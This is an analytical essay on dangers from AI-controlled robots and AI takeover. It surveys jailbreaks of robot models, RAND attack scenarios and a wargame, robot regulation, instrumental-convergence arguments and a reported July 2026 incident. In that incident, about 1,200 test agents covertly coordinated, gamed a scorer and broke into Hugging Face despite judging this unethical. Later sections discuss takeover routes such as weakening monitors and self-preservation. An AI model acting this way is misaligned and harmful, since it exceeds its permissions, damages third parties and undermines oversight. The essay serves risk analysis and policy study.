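Attackers can also exploit such a model. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, lists deliberate physical harm among the main dangers of AI in physical machines. Another version of the paper, *Embodied AI* (2025), cites experiments in which researchers "jailbroke" AI-controlled robots by wording requests so that the AI ignored its safety rules. This requires no programming error. If thousands of robots run the same model, wording that works on one will probably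 work on the others. The model itself is therefore a shared flaw, although an attacker must still get the words to every robot.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, ask what could happen if these obstacles disappeared. They work at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Their "robots" include drones, self-driving cars and household machines as well as humanoids, and they assume that AGI either helps the attacker or is the attacker. They sort the possible effects by who attacks and how much damage follows:

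| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | Continuing campaign of violence | Insurgency by humans, AI and robots | General war by humans, AI and robots |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening rival groups | Series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
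| Individuals | Stalking, threats to families, extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None given |

The table gives no probabilities. Its most questionable entry is the blank one, which implies that a lone attacker could not cause a catastrophe. That is sensible if controlling more robots takes more people, but a shared channel could let one person control many. One researcher found a weakness in Shark's vacuums that may have affected hundreds of thousands of machines. An individual might not need an organisation if an AGI planned the attack.

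Vermeer and colleagues' most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the area's oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the roads to stop emergency services and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area. The attack would also damage a significant part of the country's capacity to refine and distribute petroleum and disrupt a third of its container shipping.

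Hardly anything in this example depends on humanoids, since vehicles and drones carry out most of the attack, and the stored fuel and the explosives cause most of the damage. A fairly small number of machines could cause great harm by striking the right place, which is a better reason to guard fuel depots than to fear humanoids. Even so, putting a million people in danger does not mean that a million would die, and damage to one port would not end a society's power to govern itself. To cause a catastrophe as defined here, attackers would have to succeed in many places or prevent recovery for a long time.

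Humanoids matter more for the recovery. Vermeer and colleagues warn that trained people might be scarce after an attack if robots had taken over much of the repair work. Suppose robots did four fifths of the repairs on a power network, and their owners had to switch them all off until somebody could tell which ones the attacker controlled. The remaining human workers would need ten weeks for what used to take two, even without the extra damage from the attack. Repair crews are human today, so this danger would arise only if humanoids became much more useful. A utility could reduce it by keeping enough trained people, but it would have to pay wages that it bought the robots to save.

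Vermeer and colleagues are especially concerned about China, whose companies already dominate the world market for humanoids and might become the main suppliers of robots to the United States. A government that could compel a manufacturer to send out a malicious update would not need a flaw, because the robots would accept the update from their proper source. Better programming would not prevent this. However, Moolenaar's accusation against Unitree does not prove that any government has done this.

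### A practice run for a robot attack

RAND has also studied how a government might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, with a RAND facilitator as National Security Advisor, and had to advise the president on how to respond.

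In the first of the game's two turns, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks are arriving from other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

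Each run had 11 to 14 participants, for a total of 50. Seven were current or former senior officials, whom RAND calls principals, and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience.

In the first turn, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need to cooperate quickly with China to close off networks. The players saw that it would be very hard to mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Blaming the wrong attacker could therefore start a war between two countries that were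 both victims.

After the announcement that AI agents were responsible, players in all four runs said that cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital, and they wished that their government and China's had set up a private channel beforehand. They wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. They also found it hard to judge the AI's goals because it did not communicate. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that the government would need to coordinate its response.

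The players thought the country was badly prepared. They wanted to shut down the infected machines and leave the rest running, but they did not know which machines were vulnerable or whether the government could carry out such a shutdown, which would need the help of many private companies, some of them abroad. Players in two runs also disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines, with some objecting that people would also smash equipment the country needed to recover. Even without knowing who the attacker was, players could agree on some measures, such as stronger protection for critical infrastructure and plans for neutralising dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

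Despite its name, the exercise provides little evidence about humanoids. Robots are one target among several, and humanoids aren't treated separately. The results on attribution would probably have been much the same if the attackers had struck only power stations. The designers chose the 26 deaths, the spread of the AI agents and their takeover of factories in advance, so the exercise can't show that any of these is likely or even possible. Smith and colleagues present it as a way to explore decisions about an uncertain future. It is fair evidence of what worried 50 informed people during a two-hour session with a frightening briefing.

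The finding about shutdown applies more directly to robots. Officials can telephone a power station's operator, but a million humanoids might have hundreds of thousands of owners. Michael Vermeer and Gregory Smith worked on both RAND publications, so the two publications don't independently confirm each other.

### Limits on civilian robots

Vermeer and colleagues arrange the possible protections in a three-layer pyramid. The bottom layer is safe design, so that a robot that breaks down goes somewhere harmless and waits. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, including liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and bans on the most dangerous combinations of features. They consider the worst combination to be mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI. A humanoid that could do what its makers promise would come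 close to having all three.

Several of their proposals would make it harder to reach many robots at once. One is that robots should accept new software only when they are at rest and connected by wire to an authorised charging station. This would block radio updates, the fastest route to a whole fleet. Humanoids have to recharge often, so urgent fixes would not wait long. However, if the charging stations all download their software from one server, an attacker who captures that server could still reach the whole fleet. The wired connection would help most if each station also checked the software independently, and if robots ignored every radio signal except those from authorised controllers. Researchers found a way into Unitree's robots through the Bluetooth connection used to set them up.

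Another proposal would require robots to have a receiver that puts them into a safe shutdown if they malfunction. The robot would first keep away from people, then from critical infrastructure, and finally go to a safe place to await repair. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted something similar. But some doubted that a shutdown command would work on a robot an attacker already controlled, and suggested building the switch physically into the robot.

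The receiver would also be a shared channel. Anyone who took control of it could stop every robot in the country, which would be a serious attack if hospitals and power companies depended on them. Weak controls of this kind already exist. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi send commands, including the emergency stop. Another flaw could lock out the real operator. The Spanish agency's notice listed no solution. Most humanoids would also have to sit or lie down before shutting off to avoid falling.

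Vermeer and colleagues also suggest keeping AGI out of robot controllers and using narrower AI for navigation and particular tasks. They would bar AGI from writing or downloading a controller without direct human authorisation. These rules would give some protection against an AI that tried to run inside the robots, but less against a human hijacker, who can give a narrow system a harmful task that it can already perform.

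The broadest proposal is to prefer specialised robots to general ones. Manufacturers would include only the hardware and software that a job requires and would have to justify anything extra. A robot that never needs to grip things would have no hands. This would limit the harm even if every other protection failed, because a hijacked floor cleaner can do very little. But it would also remove versatility, the main reason for buying a humanoid.

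Vermeer and colleagues concede that nearly all comprehensive restrictions on robots, and perhaps all of them, would weaken a country's economic competitiveness. They also expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. For most robots they therefore prefer rules that depend on the setting, so that an ordinary office could use machines that a military command centre could not. But they want to ban armed, AGI-enabled robots in all civilian settings. Enforcement would be difficult. Malicious builders would ignore the rules, legitimate companies might obey the wording but evade the purpose, and inspectors could hardly keep up with millions of machines. If one country banned generally capable robots, its rivals could still build them.

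Perlo and colleagues, who reviewed rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, put more weight on adapting existing laws. Drones in the United States must broadcast their identity and location, and British drones must be able to land safely if they lose communication. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 bars machines from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. This rule suits a robot arm behind a fence, but it is unclear what the defined task would be for a humanoid marketed as able to attempt almost any household task.

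Perlo and colleagues recommend that governments certify robots before the public can use them. Each model would come with a description of its training, its safety results and the places it was designed for, and auditors would check the manufacturers. Tests would cover cybersecurity and resistance to jailbreaking. Certification could catch a shared flaw before a company sells 100,000 robots that have it, but testing would need to continue after the sale because an update can introduce a new flaw. Perlo and colleagues say that the rules on monitoring robots in use are still unclear. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires records of a robot's safety decisions to be kept for one year, and its AI Act requires at least six months.

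Perlo and colleagues would also have robots carry "black boxes" that record what the sensors detected and, if possible, how the AI reasoned in the minutes before an accident. After a mass hijacking, these records could help officials identify the attacker, which the players in RAND's exercise wanted most. But they concede that the recorders would give hackers another target and hold a lot of private information.

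Perlo and colleagues consider several objections to regulation, including that customers might reward safe manufacturers without a new law, and that weak batteries and limited computing power restrict what robots can do for now. They reply that competition can also push companies to sell products too early, and that engineers may overcome the physical limits. Neither side has much evidence yet. Unitree's faster response in 2026 may be partly due to the bad publicity of 2025, but Laflamme's findings show that publicity had not prevented new flaws from reaching customers.

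Their review leaves out China, although they note that officials there have announced rules on wireless software updates for self-driving cars, partly because an update can conceal a defect. Similar rules for humanoids would cover nearly every one now on the market, but would not reassure a foreign buyer who fears an update ordered by the Chinese government itself.

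## AI systems that would command robots for their own ends

Protections against hijacking mostly block outsiders. They do much less against an AI system that already has authorized access, such as one that writes a robot maker's software or runs its fleet. Such a system could send harmful commands through the proper channel with a valid login. Police and generals have long experience with the motives of human attackers, but an AI system's motive is the most disputed part of this scenario.

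Several things would have to be true at once for AI systems commanding robots to cause a catastrophe, and evidence for one of them does little to support the others. An AI system would need goals that its makers did not intend. Control over people or resources would have to serve those goals well enough for the system to pursue it. Many copies of the system would have to work together, and they would need some way of acting in the physical world. To do without people altogether, they would also have to keep their own computers, power stations and robots running.

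*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out and then criticises the best-known form of the argument, which comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents that merely look good enough to use. Some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people, and their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost control completely, which will be an existential catastrophe. The argument does not mention robots or specify what bodies an AI would need to get from seeking power to having all of it.

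### From an unintended goal to a takeover

Small cases of unintended goals are easy to find. One program earned rewards for leaving few dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head because the reward measured the wrong thing. Another program trained in a game where keys opened chests. When keys became plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Its reward was fine, but it had learned a habit that no longer matched the reward in new surroundings.

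Thorstad accepts that such faults will occur and that some will escape notice, but he questions whether they will be severe enough to be dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that that loss hardly counted. None of the known examples is nearly that severe, and many involve very simple programs.

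He also thinks language models have an advantage, because they understand what people mean by an instruction. Using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

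Even an AI with badly wrong goals needs a reason to seek control. One possible reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would all pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard formulation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) bases the argument on people's ability to stop a machine. A machine is less likely to achieve a goal that takes time if somebody switches it off halfway, so it has the same reason to remove that ability whether or not it likes people. A machine that has to sort one batch of parcels has this reason only until it finishes, while one that has to raise a company's profits for a decade has it for ten years. *The Veto Variable* concedes that the size of this incentive is unknown and that the argument does not predict that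 machines will act on it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea more precise. He considers an agent that always chooses the option with the best expected result by its own standards. Because we don't know those standards, he treats them as drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Roughly, a convergent instrumental goal is something such an agent would more likely than not pursue.

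A simple case shows why power tends to be useful for most goals. Suppose the world could end up in ten ways, and an agent's preferences rank them at random. If the agent stays obedient, it gets one particular outcome. If it seizes control, it can choose among the other nine. The obedient outcome has a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so the agent does better by seizing control 90% of the time. With 100 outcomes, the figure rises to 99%.

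It is often harder to tell which option gives more power in real choices than in the example. Control of a bank and control of a port are both forms of power, and which is greater depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every set of options when the agent's own goals are unknown. He concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may be of little use for prediction, except for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. With that much power, an agent could reach almost any outcome, so its particular goals matter less to the prediction.

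The example also assumes the takeover would succeed. Suppose an AI values obedience at 0.7, a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. It would gain by trying only if its chance of success were above 70%, or higher still if it could get more by negotiating with people than by obeying. Because robots change those odds, the same AI with the same goals might stay obedient in a world with 20,000 clumsy humanoids and rebel in one with 100 million capable ones. A company that tested it in the first world could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the second.

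The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an AI would pursue power, even if doing so harmed people, because power would be useful to it. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might likewise find power useful but not pursue it. A moderate desire for power would also not be enough to support the argument, since most people want some money but very few want to rule the world.

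Thorstad seems right that the arguments he examines do not establish so strong a claim, but the claim could still be true. Tarsney describes the critics' case, including earlier work by Thorstad, as mainly negative, because they find no adequate argument that AI would seek power but don't claim to have shown that it wouldn't. Some philosophers go further and doubt that a machine would have any motive to dominate.

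### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

A test soon challenged Thorstad's faith in moral understanding. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified weakness, but this was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40% of the target programs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

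About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to leave each other messages. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about the scorer.

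The agents did more than swap tips. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks, and sometimes did fail, to gather information for the group. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help their peers. GPT-4o gave Thorstad the right answer in a conversation, but these agents acted against the right answer even though they evidently knew it. However, they aimed for a passing score, a much smaller goal than the permanent control over humanity that Thorstad wants explained.

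The investigation has large gaps. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, read most of it. These copies made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain part of what they did.

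The incident is good evidence that many copies of an AI can coordinate without permission, but no robot took part, and nothing in it suggests that the copies could act physically or look after themselves. The attack had largely faded by 12 July, partly because the agents had found little of use and partly because many of them, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs. The agents depended throughout on OpenAI's computers and on a power supply that people maintained.

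Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was judging the incident's severity, not the probability of a takeover. She imagines agents setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company, drawing later models into it and weakening the systems that monitor them. The company hands over more and more of its work until the agents control how it develops AI. If governments and armed forces depend on the company's models by then, the agents could seize power by force.

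On this route, armies install the AI in their robots themselves, so it never has to break into one. Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step, the hidden operation, within about six months, or by early 2027. She calls the rest plausible, but it is considerably more speculative. It requires several generations of models to share a purpose and generals to give one company's software control of their weapons.

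### What a model would choose for a robot

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) tests AI judgement about robots more directly, using questions drawn from fiction. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Princeton University, had a language model recall the moments in 824 films, television programmes, novels and scientific books when a robot or AI made an important decision. The model described each situation and listed possible responses, good and bad, producing 9,056 questions. The researchers then scored 51 of these questions, from six works, including *R.U.R.*, "Runaround" and *The Terminator*.

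Three people labelled the answers as desirable or undesirable, and the main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched them 79.4% of the time, against about 52% for random guessing. With a "constitution", a list of written rules, its best score was 95.8%. People approved of only 21.2% of the decisions that the fictional machines had made.

The improvement from the rules is probably smaller than it looks. Without a constitution, Gemini had to classify an answer as desirable or undesirable, but with one it only had to determine whether the answer broke the rules, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is easier. They also tried an adversarial prompt that told the model to swap good and bad. Gemini's score without rules fell to 23.3%, while the best constitution kept it at 92.3%.

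These two high scores come from different constitutions. The 95.8% came from an automatically amended version of Asimov's Three Laws, which scored only 45% under the adversarial prompt. The constitution that scored high under that prompt had 128 rules and more than 300,000 characters. A robot whose model had to read all of that before acting would react slowly, and no committee could easily check the constitution for mistakes.

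Sermanet and colleagues suggest that the results make the classic story of a machine that turns the world into paperclips unlikely, because a machine clever enough to take over the economy would understand that its makers didn't want this. That is a good answer to stories about misunderstanding, which are common. In a wider sample of fiction, their model attributed 14.8% of the bad decisions to misread instructions, 5.1% to self-preservation and only 0.3% to strategic advantage. But instrumental convergence doesn't depend on misunderstanding, because a machine could know exactly what people want and still give it too little weight, as the agents in July apparently did.

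The benchmark can't settle this, because Gemini only judged answers it was given and never had to act, let alone under pressure to finish a task. Gemini also already knew the stories, and the benchmark changed at least one of them. In *The Terminator*, the military computer Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat to itself, but in the benchmark's version it wants to preserve life on the planet. This change removes self-preservation from the story, which is the motive that matters most to the argument about power.

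Research on the safety of robot foundation models is still young. Engineers know a good deal about keeping a robot arm from hitting somebody, but a robot that takes instructions in plain language also has to recognise when a normally harmless movement would be dangerous, such as setting down a pan of hot oil beside a toddler. According to Sermanet and colleagues, one earlier project wrote a constitution by hand for a language model that directed robots, and made the model criticise its own plans. Other groups have worked on robots that notice unusual situations or ask a person when unsure.

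Most of this work is about accidents and bad instructions. It could still help against a misaligned AI that commanded robots from outside, if each robot's own model checked the orders and refused the harmful ones. That protection would disappear if the AI could also replace the robots' models.

### Why an AI would need bodies

An AI without robots could still hire, deceive or blackmail people. In a discussion under an older article at Understanding AI, the article's writer doubted that an AI could produce an army this way, even if it had a trillion dollars and could do the office work of a million people. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Its workers would notice what they were building, and some would tell the authorities. On a remote island, it would first have to build ports and airfields, and governments would wonder about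 the deliveries. He expected governments to stop it long before it became a global threat.

This argument is convincing for an AI that starts with nothing, but less so for one that takes over robots other people have built, or that a government has already put in charge of weapons. The writer's own advice was to keep AI away from weapons and essential infrastructure. One reader proposed banning robots that are as dexterous as people. Another preferred to let each operator control up to ten robots, but only from the same site. The first replied that inspectors can check for good hands much more easily than for a wireless connection. That would make a ban easier to enforce, but the ban would also outlaw the useful humanoids that manufacturers are trying to build.

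Robots matter even more after a takeover, when the AI would still need electricity. Unless it had enough capable robots to maintain the power supply, it would have to keep human electricians alive and reasonably willing to work.

### How long until AI could do without people

Cotra has tried to turn this condition into something people can forecast. In January 2026, in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the robots would mainly have to keep the power on and the buildings standing. For the population to grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations. In the long run they would have to cope with shortages, their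 own pollution and solar storms.

Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for human extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy itself too. She doesn't claim that every takeover needs it. AI systems might rule the world securely while people still did essential physical work. The requirement for extinction assumes an AI that cares what happens afterwards, and one that could achieve its goal before the power failed might not.

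Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten (by early 2036). Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, considers 20 years the shortest plausible timeline. In their debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee put the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

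Much of the gap between Cotra's and Lee's views comes from what they think is wrong with today's humanoids. Cotra believes that the robots' AI holds them back more than their bodies do, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make robots useful without a new generation of hardware. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He argues that nobody will make money from a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, however clever the robot is.

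His experience with simpler robots makes him cautious. Six years before the debate, he reported on Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunches around a university campus. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary human abilities to a fleet of 100 million or a billion that owners can afford and repair.

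Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Running a chip factory depends partly on tacit knowledge, or skills people have never written down, such as knowing which setting stops a particular machine from failing.

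Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because demand for AI chips makes it profitable to automate the work. Cotra adds that a sufficiently intelligent system could fill any gaps by reading textbooks and learning through trial and error. This is a reasonable answer for chip factories, where a great deal of money is at stake, but it is less convincing for the thousands of suppliers further back in the supply chain, where automation may not be profitable. For those suppliers, Cotra's argument relies on general-purpose robots that can learn almost any job.

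Lee's best argument concerns supply chains. Someone has to be at the mine in Chile when the machinery jams, and someone else has to climb the telephone pole, so the workers cannot all be in one city. He expects robots to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while a person does the rest, and he thinks even an AI that made all the decisions would need tens of millions of human workers. Cotra considers it plausible that an AI with millions of robots would need only thousands. She warns that an AI that needed so few people could get by with those it had coerced or won over.

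The last few per cent of automation matter a great deal. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems going. If the figure is 30 million, automating 99% of their work would still leave a need for 300,000 people, and reducing that to 3,000 would mean automating 99.99%. Lee recalls that Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long 99.99% would take.

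Cotra and Lee agree on some of the evidence that should change their minds. Cotra wants graphs of how robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies are making. If general-purpose robotics stagnates over the next few years, she will push back her forecast for the robot route, though she also allows for a route in which superintelligent AI invents microscopic machines that copy themselves. Lee will watch the number of humanoids, their abilities and above all their cost and ease of repair. He says a rapid rise in numbers would count against his view even if the robots were not very good. They differ about specialised machines. If robots improve quickly but few of them are humanoid, Lee will conclude that people are still essential, whereas Cotra would count any machine that takes over part of AI production.

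Humanoid robot shipments have been far higher in 2026 than in 2025, which supports Cotra over Lee on production numbers. But few of the new robots do physical work, and one that overheats as quickly as the G1 is poorly suited to maintaining a power grid. Lee's objections about durability and repair are much better supported than his doubts about production.

### Robots that build robots

Forecasts of self-sufficiency depend heavily on how fast robots could multiply once they can make each other. This process is usually called an industrial explosion, and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, developed an account of it with Rose Hadshar. A factory run by people grows only as fast as its owners can find workers. If robots do all the work, including building more factories and robots, the workforce grows with output, and the whole system can keep doubling.

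In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill revisit the account's three phases. In the first, AI systems direct human workers and make them more productive. The second phase brings "autonomous replicators", which are factories and robots that reproduce themselves without people. The third is manufacturing with atomic precision. They consider the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources might set.

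AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses a different method and gets a slower rate. It starts from input–output tables, the US government's records of what each industry buys from every other, and uses them to estimate how long a fully automated economy would take to produce a second copy of everything it uses. By this estimate, physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now.

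Going from about 58,000 humanoids, the number that makers had shipped by September 2026, to Lee's 100 million would take just under 11 doublings. Reaching a billion would take a little over 14. At one doubling a year, this growth would take 11 to 14 years, which is within the 10 to 20 that Lee allows after a good prototype. At one doubling a week, it would take about three months. Yearly doubling is therefore compatible with most of Lee's forecast, as long as a good prototype is a long way off. Weekly doubling would overturn the forecast, but machines that could reproduce that quickly would probably look nothing like people.

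Both rates are for an economy that needs no people, and production could grow only as fast as its slowest input. If robots could make every part of a robot except its precision gears, the fleet's growth would be limited by how fast human workers made gears. According to AI Frontiers, the machinery that AGI would need for physical work is relatively straightforward to build. Lee disputes this, and input–output tables can't settle the disagreement because they record what industries buy but not what their workers know.

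### A long war or a quick takeover

A capable AI would have little reason to start the kind of long war against people that is common in fiction. As long as people can switch off its computers and refuse to repair its power stations, an open attack would give them reason to do both. The AI would do better to stay useful and wait until it could safely do without people. By then, they might have very little to fight with.

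Cotra describes that later situation in another Planned Obsolescence article. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when the industry could still produce something if all the people left. It reaches "parity" when removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. A barely self-sufficient AI population has reached adequacy in producing AI. She argues that by the time it reached supremacy, every country would rely completely on an automated military, and a takeover would be "trivial".

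There might be no fighting at all. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* distinguishes a scenario in which superhuman AI rapidly destroys humanity from one in which it gradually gains control by accumulating power and resources. In the gradual scenario, people could lose the ability to govern themselves without ever seeing an armed robot. Neither scenario requires malice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so because the company had something they thought they needed, not because they were hostile to it.

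The expectation of a quick result depends on the AI judging its chances well and being able to wait. The agents in July attacked another company because they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them. An AI that expected its makers to replace it within months might also act early, despite poor odds. Most such attempts would presumably fail quickly, but a partial failure could leave copies of the AI running on stolen computers, or leave the AI in control of factories and robots in one region.

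In a long conflict, people would have a large advantage for as long as the AI depended on a working power grid, because they can survive for months without electricity, though badly and with many deaths, while a data centre can't run without it. The side that could repair things faster would probably win, and at present only people can make repairs.

None of these writers gives a probability for violent conflict involving robots. The closest figures are Cotra's and Lee's forecasts of AI self-sufficiency, which cover what AI could do but not whether it would attack anyone. If an AI that values its own survival must be self-sufficient before it kills everyone, Lee's estimate implies a chance below 10% that such an AI will cause human extinction within 20 years. The chance is lower still if most self-sufficient AI systems would leave people alone. Cotra's estimate sets no useful upper limit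 on this risk, and neither forecast limits the chance of a takeover that keeps human workers alive.

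## Why humans and machines might fight instead of settling

Even an AI system that wanted something people have, and controlled enough robots to take it, would have a reason not to fight. War destroys power stations, chips and factories that both sides want, and either side might lose. If both can foresee this, they should prefer a deal that avoids the damage. Political scientists have long studied why states so often fail to reach such deals, and a few philosophers and lawyers now apply their answers to AI. They assume, though it is still disputed, that some AI systems will have lasting goals of their own and enough power to make bargaining worthwhile.

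### Why there should always be a deal

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave the standard account of why war is puzzling. Two sides that go to war know beforehand that fighting will bring losses, so they could agree on roughly the result they expect and avoid those losses. Saying that each side expected to gain from fighting explains little, because a deal might have given both of them more.

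In his simplest example, two people divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives both more than $30 beats fighting.

The same reasoning applies to humans and machines. Suppose they dispute resources worth 1 in total, such as the world's computing power and the electricity that runs it. The machines would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. Fighting would cause losses of a for the machines and b for the humans, in the same units. The machines can expect p − a from a war, so they should refuse any smaller share. The humans can expect 1 − p − b, so they should refuse any deal that gives the machines more than p + b. Any machine share between p − a and p + b is better than war for both sides. Political scientists call these deals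 the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the combined losses from war.

If p is 0.6, a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.8. A deal that gave the machines 0.65 would leave the humans 0.35, and each side would be 0.15 better off than if it fought. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* points out that such a range exists whatever the odds and the size of the losses, as long as war causes some loss. A stronger side gets a better deal, but its strength alone doesn't explain why the two sides would fight.

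Fearon needs a few assumptions to get this result. The sides must be able to divide what they are fighting over, or compensate each other in some other way. They must also not enjoy gambling, so they must like a guaranteed half at least as much as an even chance of everything. He thinks this is true of nearly all leaders, who want to keep their territory and power, though Hitler may have been an exception.

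This assumption is less safe for an AI whose goals nobody intended. Suppose the machines value a share x of the resources at x⁴, so that half the resources are worth only a sixteenth as much to them as the whole. An AI with a project that needed nearly everything might have preferences like this. War would still be worth 0.5 to the machines, but they would need a share of at least 0.84 to accept a deal, which is more than the humans' limit of 0.8, so no deal would be possible. An AI that had little use for extra resources would be much easier to satisfy. If it valued a share at its square root, it would settle for a quarter.

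### Disagreeing about who would win

The range can also vanish if the two sides expect different results. Suppose the machines think p is 0.7 and the humans think it is 0.3. The machines want at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the humans offer at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Some deal would in fact be better than war for both sides, whatever the true odds are, but no deal looks better to both. This happens whenever the machines' estimate exceeds the humans' by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Here the estimates differ by 0.4, and the combined losses are 0.3.

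Rational opponents could in principle compare what they know and correct their estimates. Fearon therefore argues that ignorance alone is not enough to cause war, and that something must also stop the sides from sharing information. Each side gets a better deal if it seems stronger than it is, so neither can simply believe the other. A side may also lose an advantage by revealing it. For example, an AI that had found a way into the power grid could hardly prove it without showing the humans which vulnerability to fix.

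In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks that such disagreements are unusually likely between people and AI. He considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. Their abilities are hard to measure, partly because the usual tests were not designed for this purpose, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. The war might be fought mainly over networks and data, for which there is little precedent, and biological or chemical weapons might not harm a computer. Developers cannot read a trained system's plans in advance, and a system that behaved predictably in tests may do something surprising elsewhere. It may also make decisions far faster than people can, which would affect the fighting in ways that are hard to predict.

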